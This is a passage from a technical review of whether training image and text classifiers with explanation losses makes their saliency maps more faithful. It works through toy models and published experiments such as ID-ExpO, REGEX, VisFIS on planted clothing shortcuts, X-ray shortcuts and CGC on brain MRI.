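A sharp or well-separated map is easier to read. The argument that training for such maps also makes them more faithful needs two premises, and a third if the training is supposed to improve the classifier too:

1. Training improves the property on new inputs, not just on the training set.
2. It does so by changing which evidence the classifier uses.
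3. A map with the property is closer to what the classifier uses.

The premises about new inputs and closeness are enough to conclude that the maps become more faithful. The premise about evidence matters if the loss is also meant to remove a shortcut.

### Improving the property on new inputs

This mostly holds for sharpness. Adversarial training raised the Gini index on every dataset that Gong et al. and Bhusal et al. tested. There is less evidence for separation, since Wang et al. showed examples of separated maps but did not report the average overlap on test images.

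A loss can improve the quantity in its formula without improving the property that quantity is meant to represent. *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) added a penalty to adversarial training on how much a map changes under random noise. With the penalty, an attacker who altered an image to make its map resemble another image's map got much closer to the target, although steadier maps might be expected to be harder to forge. On CIFAR-10, with a small convolutional network, the squared distance to the target map after the attack was 6.9 without the penalty and 1.3 with it (in units of 10⁻⁷). But the distance before the attack had also fallen, from 16.9 to 3.6, because the maps of different images had become more alike. This similarity can itself lower the penalty, since a map that is the same for every image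 does not change under noise.

### Changing the map without changing the evidence

The example with three bird species showed that a classifier's logit maps can change while all of its predictions stay the same. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, give the general form of this change. Add the same function $g(x)$ to every logit. It may depend on the image in any way, but not on the class. The softmax then gives

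$$\frac{e^{z_k+g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+g(x)}} = \frac{e^{g(x)}\,e^{z_k}}{e^{g(x)}\sum_j e^{z_j}} = p_k$$

so every probability is the same as before, on every image. The gradient of each logit, however, becomes

$$\frac{\partial (z_k+g)}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i} + \frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}$$

Since $g$ can be any function, it can be chosen to make the map of any one logit the gradient of any function $h$. For A's logit, this choice is $g = h - z_A$.

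In the bird example, which extends the first toy model, $g(x) = -2x_1$ removes the overlap between the maps for A and B. It also makes A's map sharper, reducing its entropy from 1.5 bits to 1 bit. The map is more faithful to the probability too, since it now ranks patches 2 and 3 first, which lowers the deletion score from 0.529 to 0.413. A loss that had this effect would improve the map without changing how the classifier uses evidence.

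This is possible in any linear classifier with two classes and no negative weights, because subtracting the smaller of the two weights on each patch brings the overlap to zero. With more classes, subtracting the second-highest weight on each patch leaves at most one class with a positive weight there, so maps that show only positive scores don't overlap.

Cross-entropy does not prevent such a shift. Its derivative with respect to logit $k$ is $p_k - 1$ for the correct class and $p_k$ for the others, so raising all the logits equally changes the loss at a rate of $\sum_k p_k - 1 = 0$. In the training step worked out earlier, the overlap penalty lowered both weights on patch 1 by 0.2. Only the cross-entropy changed the difference between the weights, which determines the predictions.

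Ordinary training usually includes a small penalty on large weights, which resists some shifts. Among last layers that differ only by a shared shift, the penalty is smallest when each feature's weights average zero over the classes. In the first toy model, that gives A the map (0, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5), which is proportional to the gradient of $p(A)$. Whether the penalty is strong enough to matter depends on its coefficient relative to λ.

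In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) made such a shift in a VGG19 trained on ImageNet. They summed the activity of all the channels in the top left corner of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. Grad-CAM maps of the logits then highlighted the top left corner of each example image, whether the target was a football, a maze or a dog. Grad-CAM maps of the probabilities didn't change. Lerma and Lucas made the change by hand and showed only a few images, so their result shows that such a shift is possible but isn't evidence that explanation losses produce one. They suggest that the shift could happen unintentionally, since the original and altered networks have the same classification loss.

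The experiments by Chen and colleagues come closer to showing what training does. They gave their penalty a positive weight to make the maps steadier and a negative weight to make them less steady. On CIFAR-10 with the small network, the distance after an attack ranged from 1.3 to 7.6, while accuracy stayed between 64.6% and 64.9% on intact images and between 34.9% and 35.3% under attack. So maps can change a lot with little change in accuracy. But equal accuracy doesn't prove that networks use the same evidence, because two networks can get the same number of images right for different reasons. The pattern also had exceptions, such as a ResNet-18 whose accuracy on intact images fell from 67% to 39% with the negative weight.

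Explanation losses can change the evidence a classifier uses, as the recovery in test accuracy on Decoy MNIST showed, but the loss used there relied on annotations.

### Sharper maps that are less faithful

The shared shift also undermines the premise that a map with the property is closer to what the classifier uses. The four versions of the first toy model in the table all give $p(A) = 0.731$ on the toy image and identical probabilities on every other image.

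| Added to both logits | Map for A | Overlap with B | Entropy (bits) | Deletion score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (2,1,1,0) | 0.571 | 1.50 | 0.529 |
| $-2x_1$ | (0,1,1,0) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.413 |
| $+5x_1$ | (7,1,1,0) | 0.824 | 0.99 | 0.529 |
| $+20x_4$ | (2,1,1,20) | 0.936 | 0.90 | 0.777 |

Adding $5x_1$ makes the map slightly sharper than subtracting $2x_1$ does, but puts 78% of the attribution on patch 1, which has no effect on the probability. Adding $20x_4$ makes the map even sharper, but puts 83% of the attribution for A on patch 4, which is evidence for B, and gives the worst deletion score any order of these patches can produce. A sharpness loss based on entropy would rank these four versions almost in reverse order of faithfulness.

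Overlap between classes' maps is a better guide to faithfulness here, because the version with no overlap also has the best deletion score. But less overlap doesn't always mean more faithful maps, since two classes can share real evidence.

The map (2,1,1,20) is still exact for A's logit, which falls by 20 when patch 4 turns black. A deletion test that recorded the logit would therefore score the map highly. For this reason, Srinivas and Fleuret recommend that deletion tests measure the change in probability or accuracy rather than in the logit.

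They also propose treating $e^{z_k(x)}$ as a measure, up to a constant, of how typical image $x$ is of class $k$. The gradient of the logit then shows which changes would make the image more typical of the class according to the network. Adding $g(x)$ to every logit changes which images count as typical but not which class is most probable, so a classifier can make the same predictions with any such model of typical images. In their view, ordinary networks have readable gradients because training happens to make this implicit model resemble real data. If so, a map that traces the outline of a dog may reflect what dogs look like more than how the network tells dogs from cats.

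### Explaining probabilities or differences between logits

An obvious reply is to compute the map from an output that a shared shift can't affect. The gradient of a probability is

$$\frac{\partial p_A}{\partial x_i} = p_A \sum_j p_j \left(\frac{\partial z_A}{\partial x_i} - \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

The probability map contains only differences between logit gradients, so $g$ cancels. It also cancels in the difference between two logits, which Finer-CAM uses when γ = 1. On the toy image, all four versions in the table have the same probability map, (0, 0.197, 0.197, −0.197). A shared shift could not improve an explanation loss on this map.

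But probability gradients shrink as the classifier becomes confident. With two classes, the formula multiplies the difference in logit gradients by $p_A(1-p_A)$, which is 0.197 in the toy model but about 0.001 when $p_A = 0.999$. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that noise from training can easily dominate such small gradients. An L1 penalty on the probability map would also reward overconfidence, which is a new way to satisfy the loss without changing the evidence. For example, multiplying all the weights of the first toy model by 10 cuts the map's L1 norm from 0.59 to 0.0014 without changing any label.

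Differences between logits don't have this problem, but they leave out shared evidence, as Finer-CAM does.

Probability and loss gradients can also change a lot when the output hardly changes. Srinivas and Fleuret add a small, rapid oscillation, $\epsilon \sin(mx)$, to the loss. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the loss never changes by more than 0.001, but each component of its gradient can change by up to 10. The largest component for the first toy model is 0.269. This oscillation is an extreme case, and it barely affects methods that compare outputs on whole altered images. For example, if an output never changes by more than ε, no Shapley value for that output changes by more than 2ε.

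Whether it is better to explain logits or probabilities depends on the method. In the experiments in *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), methods in the Grad-CAM family tended to do better with probabilities, and those that integrate gradients along a path did better with logits. Results for plain gradient methods varied. Explaining logits also improved localisation for both the gradient and the integration methods, so a researcher who judges maps by their agreement with object outlines may choose logits, even though a shared shift can alter them.

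### Training on the faithfulness score itself

Another reply is to train directly on deletion and insertion scores instead of using sharpness or separation as a stand-in for faithfulness. These scores use the classifier's probabilities on altered images, so a shared shift can improve them only by improving the ranking of the features.

Yoshikawa and Iwata (2024), in *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers*, do this with a method called ID-ExpO. The obstacle is the ranking step. A small change in the scores usually leaves the order of the pixels as it was, so the deletion score has no useful gradient with respect to the map. They therefore replace the all-or-nothing choice of the top $s$ pixels with a gradual one:

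$$r_j = \frac{1}{1+e^{-T(\phi_j - t_s)}}$$

Here $\phi_j$ is the score of pixel $j$, and the threshold $t_s$ lies halfway between the $s$-th highest score and the next one. $T$ controls how abrupt the boundary is and equals one over the average gap between neighbouring scores. The insertion image is $r \odot x + (1-r) \odot b$, where $b$ is the replacement value, and the deletion image is $(1-r) \odot x + r \odot b$.

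For the map (2,1,1,0), $T$ is 1. "Removing the top patch" then removes 62% of patch 1, 38% each of patches 2 and 3, and 18% of patch 4. This only roughly approximates the real test. In a map with many different scores, the boundary affects only a small part of the ranking.

The two terms in the loss are averages over the $S$ steps of the test:

$$\Omega_{ins} = -\frac{1}{S}\sum_s \log p_y(\text{insertion image}_s), \qquad \Omega_{del} = -\frac{1}{S}\sum_s \log\frac{p_y(x)}{p_y(\text{deletion image}_s)}$$

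The first loss is the cross-entropy on images that show only the top pixels. The second rewards a large fall in probability when those pixels are removed, and it includes an extra copy of the ordinary cross-entropy, $-\log p_y(x)$. The second loss has no lower limit, because the probability on the deletion images can always get closer to zero. The classifier can therefore keep lowering it by becoming more certain of a wrong answer on those images, even though missing evidence justifies at most uncertainty. Yoshikawa and Iwata tried a bounded alternative, $-\log(1 - p_y)$ on the deletion images, but found that the unbounded version gave the best balance between accuracy and the two scores.

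They fine-tuned ResNet-18 networks on two ten-class photograph datasets, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, and small networks on six tabular datasets. The attribution methods included Grad-CAM and LIME, which fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs on randomly masked copies of the input and uses the coefficients as the map. Training with LIME took a lot of computation, because with 200 copies of each image and batches of 128, each update required 25,600 masked images. Like the losses, the tests stopped after the top 30% or 50% of the pixels.

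ID-ExpO had the best insertion and deletion scores in all the image experiments except those with Grad-CAM on STL-10. For Grad-CAM on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the results were:

| Fine-tuning | Both scores improved (% of images) | Both scores worsened (% of images) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 34.6 | 11.1 |
| Penalty for changes in output under masking | 41.9 | 6.7 |
| Penalty for departing from a local linear model | 38.7 | 7.7 |
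| ID-ExpO | 57.8 | 6.9 |

Both scores improved for over a third of the images with cross-entropy alone, so the gain due to ID-ExpO is closer to 23 percentage points than to 58. With ID-ExpO, at least one score did not improve for 42% of the images, even though the network had trained on both.

The final network was chosen by a sum of validation accuracy, insertion and deletion, which gave ID-ExpO a further advantage because the other methods don't optimise insertion or deletion. Yoshikawa and Iwata therefore also report sensitivity-n, which is not part of the loss. They hid four random blocks of the image at a time and correlated the blocks' total attribution with the drop in the classifier's confidence. ID-ExpO improved this correlation on both image datasets, which is some evidence that it did more than fit the insertion and deletion scores. But sensitivity-n is also a masking test, so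 it may share their biases.

Better scores also don't mean that the maps describe the original classifier better. Training changes the classifier, not the Grad-CAM formula. With the 30% setting, accuracy on the image datasets fell below that of the other methods. Yoshikawa and Iwata explain that this setting forces the network to predict from only 30% of the pixels, which was too strong a constraint. Relying on fewer pixels can alone improve the deletion score, as the two toy models showed.

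### A similar method for text

Li, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, train language models with a related method, REGEX. It trains on text with the lowest-ranked words masked, much like saliency guided training, but doesn't optimise the test scores themselves. One loss pulls the model's attention weights towards its Integrated Gradients scores, on both the original and the masked text. Two other losses make the model more robust by penalising the gradient of the cross-entropy and how far the output moves under the most disruptive small change to the word vectors.

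Their tests are comprehensiveness and sufficiency, with sufficiency reversed so that higher is better for both. The table gives sufficiency for the ordinary model and for REGEX on SST (sentences from film reviews) and AmazInstr (Amazon reviews). DeepLift compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input, and scaled attention multiplies attention weights by their gradients.

| Ranking of words | SST, ordinary | SST, REGEX | AmazInstr, ordinary | AmazInstr, REGEX |
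|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| DeepLift | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.82 |
| Scaled attention | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.82 |

On AmazInstr, the score for Integrated Gradients more than triples, but so does the score for random words, and the lead of Integrated Gradients grows only from 0.01 to 0.06. Comprehensiveness falls from 0.29 to 0.19 for Integrated Gradients and from 0.26 to 0.16 for random words, so the lead stays at 0.03. The model has become much better at classifying fragments of text, whichever words they contain. The results for DeepLift are more convincing, since its lead in sufficiency grows from 0.05 to 0.30. On SST, the score for random words falls while the scores for all three attribution methods rise, so greater tolerance of missing words can't explain the improvement there.

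The robustness losses seem to produce most of the gain. On SST, removing the attention loss lowered DeepLift's sufficiency from 0.71 to 0.64. Removing the robustness losses lowered it to 0.42, the same as for the ordinary model, and left DeepLift's comprehensiveness at 0.17, below the ordinary model's 0.25. The attention loss is the only term computed from the attribution map, and by these two measures it did not help DeepLift without the robustness losses.

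### When masked inputs become familiar

The random rankings on AmazInstr illustrate a general objection to these results. A classifier trained on masked inputs may do better on masking tests partly because it has learned to handle such inputs. Suppose a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 on an intact image but only 0.1 once a tenth of the pixels are missing, whichever pixels they are. Its deletion and insertion scores are both about 0.19 for every map. If training with masks keeps the probability at 0.95 until half the pixels are missing, both scores rise to about 0.53. Insertion has improved and deletion has worsened, although the maps are no better or worse.

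Yoshikawa and Iwata discuss this bias and argue that it favours the methods they compare with ID-ExpO. A network trained without masks may change its prediction sharply even when an unimportant pixel is removed, which makes its scores look better than they should. In the example, that network has the advantage on deletion, but the network trained with masks has it on insertion.

Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score removes the effect in this example, and for random rankings in general. If both tests use the same replacement value and cover the whole image, each averages the classifier's output over random sets of visible pixels of every size, so the expected difference is zero for any classifier. The subtraction no longer removes the effect when the tests stop halfway, as they do for ID-ExpO, because insertion then uses only mostly hidden images and deletion only mostly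 visible ones.

Madsen and colleagues take the opposing view, that training on masked inputs makes the test valid. They argue that without such training, the model's output on a masked text reflects extrapolation. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023), the masked texts consistently resembled what the model had trained on only if its fine-tuning had included masking. They checked this separately for each attribution method, because masking the words a method ranks highest is different from masking words at random. On this view, the ordinary network's score is unreliable, and a change in the score after masked training may be a correction.

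These positions are compatible. Masked training can make the test valid for the new classifier, but a comparison with a classifier that lacked such training still mixes the effect of better maps with that of greater familiarity with masks. Fine-tuning the comparison network on randomly masked inputs, without the explanation loss, could separate the two. Li and colleagues instead compare REGEX with a model trained on cross-entropy alone. One of the alternatives to ID-ExpO did use randomly masked images in training, and both scores improved for only 41.9% of its images, so familiarity probably doesn't account for all of ID-ExpO's gain. But that method penalises any change in the output under masking, which works directly against a good deletion score.

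Another test leaves out the original classifier. Li and colleagues extracted the top fifth of the words in each AmazInstr review and trained a new classifier only on those words. With DeepLift, using REGEX to choose the words raised the new classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 69.7 to 70.7. With Integrated Gradients, the F1 score fell from 48.6 to 47.5, although the sufficiency of these maps had more than tripled. Like remove-and-retrain, this test can't show that the original classifier relied on those words.

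Srinivas and Fleuret trained some networks with penalties on the logit gradients. When each network's own maps were used to choose unimportant pixels to remove, these networks did better than an ordinary one, possibly because they tolerated missing pixels better. Srinivas and Fleuret also used the maps from the different networks to explain the ordinary network alone. The penalized networks' maps were better than the ordinary network's own gradients at predicting which pixels it didn't need. Tolerance can't explain this result, because the same network classified all the altered images. The maps must mark pixels that matter to networks of this kind, though an edge detector can also do that to some extent without reference to any network. The test is also unsuitable for a loss that changes the evidence a classifier uses, because an accurate map of the new classifier could then score badly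 on the old one.

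## Controlled tests of faithfulness after training

Masking tests are hard to interpret when nobody knows what evidence a classifier uses. Researchers who plant a shortcut in the training images can remove it later and see whether the classifier depended on it. Dembinsky and colleagues did this with pictures of clothing, in the study that found larger changes in the maps than in accuracy.

### Planted shortcuts in pictures of clothing

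Each image shows a Fashion-MNIST garment, randomly resized, rotated and placed on an unrelated photograph. The shortcut (a coloured square, a type of background or a colour cast) matches the garment's class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images, compared with 10% by chance, since there are ten classes. Dembinsky and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch and a pretrained vision transformer, with five random starts for each loss and weight.

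The losses come from *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022), a method for training networks that answer questions about pictures. Let $E$ be the garment's outline as a mask, $x_E$ the image with everything outside the garment replaced by the dataset's mean colour, and $x_U$ the image with a circle covering the garment. The map $\phi$ is the absolute input gradients, scaled to sum to 1.

- Sufficiency is the cross-entropy on $x_E$, so the network has to recognise the garment alone.
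- Uncertainty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the output on $x_U$ and equal probabilities for all classes.
- Invariance is the attribution outside the garment, $\sum_i (1-E_i)\,\phi_i$.
- Alignment is $1 - \cos(\phi, E)$, which is zero when the map matches the outline.

Sufficiency and Uncertainty train the network on masked images without computing a map, while Invariance and Alignment constrain the map on unaltered images.

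The study asks four questions about each trained network:

1. Is it more accurate on test images where the shortcut is random?
2. Does it rely more on the garment? The measure is accuracy on images with only the garment minus accuracy on images with only the shortcut.
3. Does more of the map fall on the garment? The main measure is relevance mass.
4. Is the map more faithful?

Dembinsky and colleagues used six attribution methods for the questions about maps. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients depend on derivatives. Occlusion hides one square of the image at a time and records the change in the logit. LIME and SHAP hide random combinations of regions.

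The faithfulness measure, the Decaying Degradation Score (DDS), removes pixels in 20 equal steps, once from the top of the ranking and once from the bottom. Let $M_i$ be 1 if the network still predicts its original class after $i$ steps from the top, and 0 otherwise, and let $L_i$ be the same for removal from the bottom. Then

$$\text{DDS} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(L_i - M_i), \qquad w_i = \Big(1 - \frac{i-1}{n}\Big)^3$$

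A higher score is better. The first step has a weight $w_i$ of 1, and the eleventh has a weight of 1/8. For LIME and SHAP, each step removes one region.

### Masked images changed behaviour more than map losses did

The ordinary networks learned the shortcuts. As the shortcut became more reliable in the training data, the ResNet's accuracy rose on test images with the same shortcut and fell on images with a random one.

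Sufficiency gave the clearest improvement when the shortcut was random, especially for coloured squares and strongly correlated backgrounds. Masking removes both and leaves the garment intact. It can't remove a colour cast, which also tints the garment, and the gains there were weaker. The networks with better accuracy also tended to rely more on the garment. Uncertainty was the least reliable loss. It sometimes lowered accuracy on the shortcut alone, but it often also lowered accuracy on the garment alone.

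Invariance and Alignment moved the most attribution onto the garment, producing the average gain in relevance mass mentioned earlier (up to 14 points). Sufficiency produced the larger of the two accuracy gains (up to 4.8 points, against 1.6). For the ResNet, Invariance and Alignment also raised the DDS of gradient-based maps in some settings, but less consistently than they raised relevance mass.

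Sufficiency often lowered the DDS. When the background matched the class 95% of the time, the ResNet became more accurate on random backgrounds and relied more on the garment, but its DDS fell for all six attribution methods. The transformer's DDS started lower than the ResNet's in several settings and rose more often.

### Why the maps moved further than the behaviour

Dembinsky and colleagues discuss a ResNet trained with all four losses on images where the coloured square matched the class 95% of the time. Its accuracy improved when the square was random, it relied more on the garment, and its maps highlighted the garment much more. Yet the DDS fell across the attribution methods. They interpret this to mean that training moved the maps further towards the garment than it moved the network's behaviour, so the maps now understate the network's remaining sensitivity to the square. They compare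 this to Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise it.

The shared shift from the previous section shows how a map loss can have this effect. Suppose that in the second toy model, whose map for class A is (4,0,0,0), patch 1 is a watermark and the object fills patches 2 and 3. Adding $8x_2 + 8x_3$ to both logits changes the map to (4,8,8,0). Invariance falls from 1 to 0.2 and Alignment from 1 to 0.06, but every prediction stays the same, and blacking out the watermark still lowers $p(A)$ from 0.731 to 0.047. The shift can't improve Sufficiency, because with only patches 2 and 3 visible, the model gives both classes a probability of one half before and after it, so the loss stays at 0.693. The first toy model, which uses those patches, has a loss of 0.127.

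However, this shift would change the Occlusion map as much as the gradient map, because hiding patch 2 now lowers A's logit by 8. In the experiments, Occlusion, LIME and SHAP maps changed less than gradient-based ones. Some of the change was therefore probably more local, affecting the slope at the image but leaving the outputs on visibly altered images largely unchanged.

The DDS can also fall after training because the evidence covers a larger area. Suppose a network relies entirely on a coloured square that fills less than 5% of the image, and its map ranks the pixels perfectly. Removing the highest-ranked pixels first changes the prediction at the first step, while removing the lowest-ranked first changes it only at the last, so the DDS is 5.51. Suppose training then makes the network rely on a garment that fills 20% of the image, and the prediction doesn't change until half the garment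 has been removed. With an equally perfect map, the DDS is 4.51. The score is 18% lower because the network can make its prediction from less of its evidence, although the map is no worse.

This fits the results for Sufficiency particularly well. That loss does not constrain the map, so there is no obvious reason it would change the map more than the network's behaviour. Rescaling each network's score by the best and worst possible rankings, as Edin and colleagues recommend, would help separate the two explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues themselves warn that the score measures sensitivity to one kind of alteration, and that an ordinary network can score well because its map correctly highlights the shortcut.

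All four losses use the garment's outline, so the study does not directly test completeness, separation or sharpness. Sufficiency and Uncertainty are the closest to a completeness loss. Like the coverage losses, they train the classifier to give a correct answer on the kept part and an uncertain one on the remainder, but a person, not a trained selector, chose which part to keep. Invariance resembles a sharpness loss because it concentrates the map in a region, but the region is given in advance. None of the four losses compares the maps of different classes.

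### Earlier tests with mixed results

The original experiments with these losses gave more support for constraining the map. Ying and colleagues trained networks to answer questions about pictures, with each picture supplied as a set of detected objects in separate boxes. They changed how often each type of question appeared between training and testing, which makes shortcuts based on wording less effective. On computer-generated scenes, accuracy after this change was 36.8% with ordinary training. Each loss alone raised it: Alignment by 4.8 points, Sufficiency by 4.1, Invariance by 2.1 and Uncertainty by 1.5. Together they raised it by 7.0 points.

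Training on random subsets of the objects, with no annotations, raised accuracy by 2.3 points, so part of the gain from Sufficiency doesn't depend on knowing the right evidence. But when random annotations replaced the real ones in the combined method, accuracy fell to 33.3%, below that of ordinary training, so the combined method benefited from the real annotations.

Two differences could explain why Alignment did so much better here than on clothing. The inputs are separate objects rather than pixels, so a shift in attribution from one input to another is probably a better sign of which object matters. The shortcuts were also mostly in the questions, and a loss that draws attention to the relevant objects may help the network rely less on the wording.

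Ying and colleagues also compared four million individual predictions. Among the predictions with the most faithful maps, about 90% were correct when the map agreed best with the annotations and about 12.5% when it agreed least. Among those with unfaithful maps, agreement had almost no relationship with accuracy. This correlation doesn't show that improving agreement makes answers better. The combined method was the most accurate, but its average rank correlation with the annotations was lower than that of ordinary training (0.23 against 0.29).

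Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, planted shortcuts in medical images. In one task, 90% of the training X-rays with an enlarged heart came from one hospital, and the test set reversed this. In another, the direction of the X-ray beam accompanied pneumonia in the same way. They compared ordinary training with several methods that use masks of the relevant region:

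- Masked training shuffles the pixels outside the region.
- ActDiff penalises differences between the network's internal features on the shuffled and intact images.
- GradMask penalises gradients of the difference between the two logits outside the region, so a shared shift can't satisfy it.
- The last is the loss of Ross and colleagues.

The table gives the AUC on the reversed test set and the overlap between the region and the strongest pixels of the Integrated Gradients map. Both are averages over ten random starts.

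| Training | Hospital: AUC | Hospital: overlap | Beam direction: AUC | Beam direction: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Masked images | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Ross and colleagues' loss | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

On the beam-direction task, ActDiff improved the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, where 0.5 is chance, while the overlap fell from 0.05 to 0.02. GradMask gave slightly more overlap than ordinary training but still performed at chance. Better maps had come with better accuracy on a synthetic dataset of crosses with a box in one corner. That relationship did not hold on the X-rays, which is a reason for caution about the clothing results too.

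Viviano and colleagues suggest that a network can learn filters inside the permitted region that also respond to features outside it. A shortcut, such as a difference in overall exposure, may also lie within the region. In either case, the location of the attribution is weak evidence of whether the network still uses the shortcut.

### Maps from methods not used in training

If a loss changes the evidence a network uses, other reliable attribution methods should also show the change. The clothing experiments used plain gradients in training, and the gains in relevance mass carried over well to SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients but only weakly to Occlusion, LIME and SHAP. The X-ray experiments showed a similar but smaller gap between methods. On the hospital task, GradMask raised the overlap by 0.17 for both plain gradients and Integrated Gradients but by only 0.09 for an occlusion method.

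*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) reported that networks overfit to the attribution method used in their training. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023) measured this overfitting on Decoy MNIST, a set of digit images with a grey swatch that gives away the label. Their score is the percentage of the swatch that an attribution map highlights, so lower is better. The training losses penalise attribution on the swatch in input-gradient maps, in Grad-CAM maps or in both.

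| | Ordinary | Loss on input gradients | Loss on Grad-CAM | Both losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy (%) | 78.9 | 98.8 | 97.4 | 98.1 |
| Input gradient | 23.1 | 0.0 | 11.9 | 0.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 38.7 | 13.3 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 41.3 | 0.0 | 21.0 | 2.2 |
| LIME | 59.8 | 32.1 | 33.3 | 29.6 |

Each loss removes or nearly removes the swatch from the maps it trains on. The loss on input gradients also removes it from Integrated Gradients, which add up the same kind of gradient, but scores for the other methods fall less. Combining the two losses gives low scores for every method except LIME. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that training against one attribution method does not correct the model for all of them.

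The accuracy figures suggest that the attribution left on the swatch may be an error in Grad-CAM and LIME more than a sign that training failed. The network trained on input gradients reached 98.8% accuracy on the test, the same as a network trained without any swatches, so it can hardly have depended on them. A network trained on extra examples with the swatch corrected, and with no loss on any map, also recovered its accuracy (98.9%), yet it scored 14.7 for Grad-CAM and 36.9 for LIME, close to the 13.3 and 32.1 in the table. Another loss, which rewards highlighting the digit instead of penalising the swatch, raised accuracy to 96.6% while the Grad-CAM score got worse, from 38.7 to 46.8.

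Weak transfer shows that the map used in training gives too favourable a picture, since its score can reach zero while other methods still highlight the shortcut. It isn't enough on its own to show that a loss left the evidence unchanged.

### Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency

The next loss needs no annotations. Pillai, Abbasi Koohpayegani and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Explanations by Contrastive Learning*, introduced Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency (CGC), which rewards a map for moving with the image. If the image flips, so should the map. Let $g_i(x_i)$ be the Grad-CAM map for the class the network predicts on image $x_i$, and let $T_i$ be a random crop, flip or change of scale. The loss compares two maps that should be the same, the transformed map of the original image and the map of the transformed image:

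$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\text{sim}(T_i(g_i(x_i)),\, g_i(T_i(x_i)))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp\big(\text{sim}(T_i(g_i(x_i)),\, g_j(T_j(x_j)))/\tau\big)}$$

Here sim is the cosine between two maps, $n$ is the number of images in the batch and τ is 0.5. The loss falls when the matching maps agree and when the maps of other images in the batch differ from them.

Without the other images, a uniform map trivially satisfies the loss because it looks the same after any transformation. Pillai and colleagues confirmed this with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The share of relevance inside the object's box was 54.8% with ordinary training and 71.8% with CGC, but fell to 39.8% when the loss used only the matching pair.

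They also measured the loss itself on unseen images, in batches of 32, and it fell from 3.15 to 2.64. Identical maps for every image would give a loss of 3.47, and the lowest possible value is 1.65, so CGC improved the property it targets on new inputs, though far from completely.

There is less evidence that the training changed what the network uses. Relevance mass rose by 17 points with Grad-CAM, but only from 74.8% to 75.5% with Contrastive Top-down Attention, an attribution method that the training didn't use. Contrastive Top-down Attention started higher and had less room to improve, but the difference suggests that most of the change was specific to Grad-CAM. The insertion score rose from 0.486 to 0.522. Pillai and colleagues wrote that they assumed Grad-CAM was truthful, and did not set out to test whether the maps were faithful.

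### CGC on brain scans

Akter and colleagues tested whether CGC makes maps more faithful on 3,064 brain MRI slices from 233 patients, each showing one of three types of tumour. They split the data into five folds and used each once as the test set. They kept all of a patient's slices in the same fold because neighbouring slices look alike, and a network trained on some of them could do well on the others by recognising the patient.

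One ResNet-50 was trained with cross-entropy alone and another with CGC added at λ = 0.25. Radiologists had outlined the tumours, but the training did not use the outlines. The table gives averages over the folds, with standard deviations in brackets.

| | Cross-entropy | With CGC |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 93.6 (1.9) | 94.9 (1.6) |
| Pointing game (%) | 27.2 (3.8) | 36.0 (4.0) |
| Relevance mass (%) | 11.2 (1.6) | 18.0 (2.7) |
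| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 (0.06) | 0.78 (0.07) |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 (0.07) | 0.41 (0.07) |
| IROF, region removal (higher is better) | 0.57 (0.04) | 0.57 (0.07) |

The maps fell on the tumour more often, but only one of the faithfulness scores, insertion, improved. Deletion worsened and region removal stayed the same. Akter and colleagues conclude that better localisation should not count as better faithfulness. The changes in insertion and deletion were smaller than the variation between folds.

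Insertion minus deletion is 0.37 for both networks. This would happen if one network's prediction persisted longer as pixels were removed, which would raise both scores without changing the quality of the ranking. CGC passes extra cropped images through the network, which could make it more tolerant of missing regions. But the subtraction is only a rough check, because it reliably removes this effect only when insertion and deletion use the same replacement values.

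The results differed greatly between tumour types. For meningiomas, deletion improved from 0.69 to 0.41 and region removal from 0.44 to 0.53, while insertion worsened from 0.96 to 0.90. Deletion worsened on average, so it must have worsened for at least one of the other two types. For pituitary tumours, the peak of the map lay inside the tumour in only 12.7% of cases even with CGC.

The study uses one dataset, one network design and one attribution method. It also uses only one random seed, so the spread between folds doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs. CGC trains for consistency under transformation, but the study doesn't measure this beyond a few examples of flipped scans. Some random crops keep as little as 8% of the image and may leave out the tumour. The scores also depend on how the test alters the image. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a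 study of breast MRI, lists the size of the altered regions, the replacement values and the choice between the predicted and the true class as decisions that affect the result.

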